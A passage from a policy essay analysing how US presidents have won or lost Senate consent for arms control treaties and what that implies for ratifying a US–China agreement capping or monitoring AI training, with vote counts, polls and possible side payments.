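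- If an inspector leaked an American company's secrets and caused it losses, the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution unless the inspector lost immunity from lawsuits, as Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* summarizes the rule.
- The president had to certify every year that the treaty's limits on the most dangerous chemicals were not significantly harming legitimate business.
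- Any amendment to the treaty had to come back to the Senate, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained in its notes on the conditions.

Five further demands remained in dispute, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify. Clinton (1997), in *Statement on the Senate Decision*, announced that the full Senate would vote on them separately, and the Senate struck out all five.

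Helms also wanted to fold several independent foreign-policy agencies into the State Department, a longstanding goal unrelated to chemical weapons. Clinton announced a plan to do much of this six days before the vote. The government completed the arms control agency's merger in 1999, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). The plan helped persuade Helms to let the treaty reach the floor, but he still voted against it.

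Lott withheld his support until the last day. In a letter to Lott, Clinton said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other members used its clauses on aid and trade to spread chemical weapons technology. Lott voted yes, and the treaty passed 74 to 26. All 45 Democrats supported it, along with 29 Republicans.

### 2010: money for the nuclear arsenal

By the time the Senate voted on New START, President Obama's party and its allies held 58 seats. The main Republican negotiator, Jon Kyl of Arizona, wanted more money for the aging laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads. In May the administration proposed to spend $80 billion on them over ten years, and in November it raised the figure to more than $85 billion. Obama also promised senators that the treaty would not limit American missile defenses.

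The Senate consented by 71 to 26 on December 22, with 13 Republicans in favor and Kyl against. Obama had promised ten years of spending, which depended on annual budgets that no president controls. Congress then appropriated less than the plan called for, partly because of a wider fight over the deficit, and Republicans accused Obama of breaking the bargain.

### 1999: a defeat

Clinton sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Helms refused to hold hearings on it until the Senate had dealt with changes to the ABM Treaty and the Kyoto Protocol. Democrats kept demanding a vote. Lott suddenly agreed to one in the autumn of 1999, when opponents already had the numbers to defeat the treaty, and allowed less than two weeks for the whole process.

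The directors of the weapons laboratories testified that they were fairly confident in the arsenal without tests but could not guarantee it. Supporters of the treaty cited the directors' confidence, while opponents cited the lack of a guarantee. Sixty-two senators asked to postpone the vote, but a few Republicans refused. The treaty lost 48 to 51, with one senator voting "present". Many regarded the vote as the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency, according to Bower (2008).

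| Treaty | Vote | Republicans in favor | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban, 1963 | 80–19 | 25 of 33 | Four military safeguards |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | 74–26 | 29 of 55 | 28 conditions, agency merger |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | 48–51 | 4 of 54 | Safeguards already in effect |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 13 of 39 who voted | More than $85 billion for the weapons complex |

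Clinton had also offered concessions to win the 1999 vote. In 1995 he announced six safeguards, including a program to maintain warheads without testing them, which cost about $4.5 billion a year by the time of the vote. But a concession wins votes only if rejecting the treaty would put it at risk, and Congress was already funding the program, so a senator could oppose the treaty and keep the money.

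When presidents won the Senate's consent, they also had months to bargain and influential Republicans to bargain with, such as Dirksen, Lott and, in 2010, Richard Lugar. Neither military support nor public opinion can explain the difference in outcomes. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs endorsed all four treaties, and about 80% of Americans favored the test ban that the Senate rejected.

Such bargains have become harder to strike. *Brakeman or booster?* examined 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021 to find which combinations of possible causes were present when the United States supported or refused a treaty. It concluded that the strength of conservative treaty skeptics in the Senate, together with other factors, contributed to the decline of arms control since the Cold War.

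### Whether a hawk pays less

Republican presidents have had much less trouble. The Senate approved Nixon's ABM Treaty by 88 to 2, Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 to 5, the first President Bush's START I by 93 to 6, and the second President Bush's 2002 treaty on nuclear reductions by 95 to 0. Those four treaties drew an average of about three opposing votes, compared with about 30 for the four in the table.

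The political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz use the term "ratification premium" for the extra concessions a dovish president has to make to get an agreement ratified. They argue that voters and senators who distrust an adversary want someone they trust to vouch for the agreement. A hawkish president can do that personally, but a dove needs endorsements from generals and skeptical senators, who can ask for something in return.

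Survey experiments support part of this. PoliSciData's *New Experiments Reveal Hawkdom's Surprising Domestic Edge in Foreign Policy* summarizes experiments in which hawkish leaders had a clear advantage at home when they sought better relations with an enemy, whether or not the effort succeeded. One reason was that voters trusted a conciliatory move more when it came from a hawk.

Another, simpler explanation for the voting record is that most Democratic senators favor arms control whoever signs the treaty, while many Republican senators oppose a treaty signed by a Democrat. A Republican president therefore starts with Democratic votes and adds votes from his own party. Timing also matters, because three of the four Republican treaties came before the two parties had moved so far apart.

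President Trump could use this advantage better than almost anyone. He has said that he is not worried about extinction and that the country must win the AI race, so few Republicans would think him naive for signing an agreement. But he also has a reason to keep talking tough. In *How Leaders Use Foreign Policy Positions to Shape their Personal Images*, Friedman (2022) argues from a survey experiment and presidential archives that hawkish positions make leaders look strong, even when voters would prefer a softer policy. A president could therefore gain politically from rejecting an AI agreement that most voters wanted.

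### Political change as an opening

Jane Vaynman (2026) thinks arms control agreements often result from political upheaval. For *Enemies in Agreement*, she collected about 225 of them, signed since 1713. She argues that upheaval in one country, such as a change of leader or social unrest, makes its rival less sure what that country will do, and that this doubt can make a formal agreement worth having.

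The effect depends on what the rival believed before. A government that expected good behavior, and had relied on informal understandings, now wants a written agreement but is content with light monitoring, which Vaynman calls hedging. A government that expected cheating, and would have signed nothing, now sees some chance of honest cooperation and may accept an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring, which she calls risking.

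In an invented example, an agreement is worth 4 to a country if its rival complies and −6 if the rival cheats, while having no agreement is worth zero. Monitoring subtracts 0.5 from the agreement's value but reduces the loss from cheating to 2, because the country can react sooner.

| Chance that the rival complies | Value without monitoring | Value with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
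| 50% | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −5.0 | −1.9 |

If a country sees a 10% chance that its rival would comply, no agreement is worthwhile. At 50%, an agreement is worthwhile only with monitoring, and at 90%, monitoring is not worthwhile. If events later convince the country that its rival would cheat, an agreement is no longer worthwhile.

Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. In December 1986, advisers in Moscow noted that Reagan was in a "serious position" at home after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections. In September 1987, Reagan's officials were still arguing about whether Gorbachev's government meant to cooperate. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December, and the Senate, newly under Democratic control, approved it.

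The situation in 2026 looks similar. A Republican president in his second term has lost both houses of Congress, and Beijing has reason to reconsider what he might sign. But Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, and Trump has never proposed a limit on AI. Beijing may also conclude that a weakened president can't win the Senate's consent. That doubt is different from the one in Vaynman's theory, and it would discourage Beijing from making concessions.

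Her theory also implies that Washington and Beijing would have to take the risking path, because each expects the other to cheat. That path requires intensive monitoring, and the technology for it is less ready than any other part of an AI agreement.

### Counting votes in the next Senate

Democrats will have 56 seats and Republicans 44 when the new Senate meets in January 2027, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). If every Democrat voted for an AI treaty, it would need 11 Republicans, a quarter of them. A third of the Republicans who voted on New START supported it, under a Democratic president. If ten Democrats voted against the AI treaty, it would need 21 Republicans, nearly half of them.

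Seventeen Democratic senators have already asked Trump for an AI agreement with China, in a letter sent on September 23, the day before he met Xi in Washington. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the letter, which asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development and cited nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as proof that rivals can verify each other's compliance. The text in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* calls for standards on development and testing, human control of autonomous systems, and "technological verification" of whatever the two countries agree to.

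Seventeen senators are a quarter of the 67 needed to approve a treaty, and asking a president to consider a pause is much easier than voting for one. Still, the letter shows that a bloc of senators would treat an AI agreement as arms control.

The same senators would resist looser export controls, the concession China is most likely to want. Van Hollen also signed a letter criticizing Trump for suspending export controls in trade talks. So did Elizabeth Warren and Ben Ray Luján, who both signed the AI letter (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*). Warren joined Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, at a news conference on the summit the day the AI letter went out, in a week when export controls dominated the Senate's argument over China (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). After the May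 summit, Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee had said that talks on keeping advanced models from terrorists and other groups could be useful but must not lead to weaker technology safeguards (Traders Union, *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats criticize Trump-Xi summit over Taiwan, trade and AI*).

Democrats also distrust Trump's bargaining. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) reported that Ron Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store to China" at the September summit. Nixon and Reagan could count on Democratic votes because Democrats thought their treaties were good in themselves. A Trump treaty that relaxed chip controls might lose the votes of some senators who had asked for an agreement.

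Republicans mostly talk about winning. Steve Daines of Montana praised the September summit for bringing stability but added that it was "very important that we continue to lead", IANS reported. In June, Brian Mast, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that the United States could extend its lead by keeping American chips from China (Senator Banks's office's *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026)). But outside Congress, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a strong AI agreement with Xi.

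Given senators' current positions, it seems a cap on training could not win 11 Republican votes unless Trump pushed for it. An agreement to give notice of large training runs would win votes more easily, because it would let American companies keep building.

### What voters say

Senators who vote yes could cite some public support in polls. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% said "too slow". About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

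Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people which of four statements about American AI companies came closest to their view. Thirty percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. But the question did not mention foreign rivals.

Support weakens when a question mentions falling behind. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to reduce that risk by accepting slower progress and perhaps losing ground. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found a majority for stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Answers to these forced choices are sensitive to wording, so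 the two results need not conflict.

Two polls from May 2026 suggest that Republican voters' support for an AI agreement depends on who negotiates it. Fox News (2026) asked registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently, and 6 in 10 Republicans chose acting independently. *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a survey of 750 Republican voters for ARI, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, ended a question by asking whether they would "support President Trump negotiating this kind of agreement with China, or oppose it". In response, 47% supported it strongly and 30% somewhat, while 9% opposed it. The questions differ in other ways, but the contrast is what one would expect if Republican voters trust Trump to deal with an adversary.

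Many Americans do not share the experts' view of who is ahead. In June the Pew Research Center (2026) found that in both parties, more people thought China led in AI than thought the United States did. Only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats thought the United States led. A voter who thinks China is ahead may see a cap as a way to hold China back, or may want the United States to catch up before accepting one.

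Voters also doubt that China would comply. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of respondents, and 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Opponents of a treaty would campaign mainly on that doubt and on the image of Chinese inspectors in an American data center.

### What an AI agreement might carry

The 1963 safeguards would apply almost directly to an AI agreement. The Defense Department could ask for more work on whatever the agreement still allowed, money for government laboratories, readiness to resume large training runs, and better intelligence on Chinese computing. Senators would add their own demands.

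| Side payment | Effect on a cap on training | Effect on notice of training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Government computing centers | Could undo it | Little |
| Security for laboratories and data centers | Helps | Helps |
| Better intelligence and monitoring | Helps | Helps |
| Stricter export controls | Could drive China away | China might tolerate it |
| A national law overriding state AI rules | No direct effect, but could lose Democrats | The same |

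Money for computing would be popular with states that want data centers, but it would endanger a cap more than any other concession. At $30,000 each, $10 billion would buy about 333,000 H100 chips, not counting buildings and power. If all the chips could work together, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the Berkeley draft, in about two hours. China would have to trust the United States never to use them for training. The test ban allowed the underground tests that Kennedy promised, but the United States could use these chips to break the cap within hours of deciding to.

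Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the new centers to use the slow connections that make large training runs difficult, and by opening them to inspectors first. The Defense Department would probably object, because it would want the chips partly to be ready to resume training.

Security spending is the best thing to offer senators in exchange for their consent. Better protection for model weights would reassure senators who fear that inspectors would steal them, and it would also keep the weights from criminals without making the models more capable. Money for monitoring wouldn't make the models more capable either, and it would pay for trials that the agreement needs anyway. To avoid the mistake of 1999, though, supporters would have to make some of this money conditional on the vote instead of securing it beforehand, which could delay urgent security work.

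Export enforcement would win votes in both parties. Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, have backed a resolution to keep advanced AI chips from China, Roll Call reported. The Senate set a precedent in 1997, when it required certification that the chemical weapons treaty would not weaken export controls and that 30 governments in an informal export-control group agreed. Those governments already wanted the controls, but China wants the American ones lifted, so a similar condition would remove the most valuable thing the United States could offer in exchange for a cap. The condition would probably not prevent an agreement on notice, because China would give up much less under one.

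A concession comparable to Helms's merger might be a national law that overrides state AI rules. Many companies and Republicans want such a law. But Maria Cantwell, who signed the September letter, takes credit for stopping a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. The White House might gain Republican votes by offering the law but lose Democratic ones.

The Senate's conditions could do as much damage as its spending. If the Senate had to approve every amendment by a two-thirds vote, as it required in 1997, governments could not easily lower a compute threshold as software improved, unless the treaty already said how. A warrant requirement would also slow challenge inspections. The Berkeley draft gives inspectors access within 24 hours, but an American judge would first want evidence of a violation, and the best evidence might be secret intelligence.

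### Ways around two-thirds

A president who cannot get 67 votes can use other routes to an agreement. The counts below assume that all 100 senators vote and that every Democrat votes in favor.

| Route | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed in 2027 | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | 11 | Yes |
| Ordinary legislation | 60 to end debate | 4 | Yes |
| Legislation with a special limit on debate | 51 | None | Yes |
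| Executive agreement | None | None | Yes, within the president's existing powers |
| Political commitment | None | None | No |

Legislation also needs a majority in the House and the president's signature. Trade agreements usually take this route, often under laws that limit debate. The Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 by 61 to 38, short of the two-thirds a treaty needs. Congress approved SALT I by joint resolution, but Senator Henry Jackson still secured an amendment that asked for equal numbers of weapons in any future treaty.

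Congress could also act without a foreign agreement. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, as *Reason* magazine described it in November. The bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. It would bind American companies whatever China did. Congress could address this by delaying the ban until the president certified that China had a matching one, much as the 1997 conditions relied on certifications.

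Executive agreements suit modest measures. Presidents used them to set up the 1963 hotline and, in 1988, to arrange notice of missile launches. An agreement to give notice of AI training runs could be made the same way if the president already had the power to collect the information. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to require companies to report their largest runs. Congress renews that act for limited periods, so the power could lapse, and a company might challenge its use in court.

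Political commitments can cover significant arms limits. The Senate never voted on SALT II, but the United States said for several years that it would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1991 the first President Bush withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from service and Gorbachev announced similar steps, without a treaty or inspections. The understanding reached in Shenzhen on humans and military AI is much less substantial. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

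The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows both the attraction and the risk of this route. Obama treated it as a political commitment. Congress passed a law that let it vote to disapprove the deal, but opponents would have needed two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. The deal therefore needed the support of only 34 senators, rather than the 67 needed for a treaty. In the end, 42 Democratic senators blocked the disapproval vote. Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. The following year he also withdrew from a treaty that the Senate had approved, so the Senate's consent gives China less protection than it may seem to.

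### Whether a cap would need Congress

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act restricts these shortcuts by requiring a treaty or a law for militarily significant limits on American arms. The requirement, in section 2573 of title 22 of the US Code, covers only action that would "obligate" the United States, so it does not apply to political commitments. The Senate has gone further in several of its resolutions and declared that it will consider such limits only as treaties.

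A cap on training is hard to classify. A chatbot that a private company sells to accountants is not an armament of the United States in any ordinary sense, and the government regulates exports of AI chips mainly as dual-use goods, not as munitions. But the armed forces use commercial models, and a cap would limit what they could buy. The case for applying the law would be strongest if the cap also covered the Defense Department's own training, as it would have to for China to take it seriously. The more supporters of a cap compared advanced AI to a weapon, the harder it would be for them to argue that the law did not apply.

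Courts would probably avoid the dispute. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of a challenge by senators to President Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan. Congress itself would then have to defend the rule, for example by refusing to fund inspections.

It would have that opportunity in any case, because a cap would need a statute to bind private companies. Congress did not pass the equivalent law for the chemical weapons treaty until October 1998, 18 months after the Senate's consent, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in May 2000. Software progress would badly weaken a compute threshold during a delay that long.
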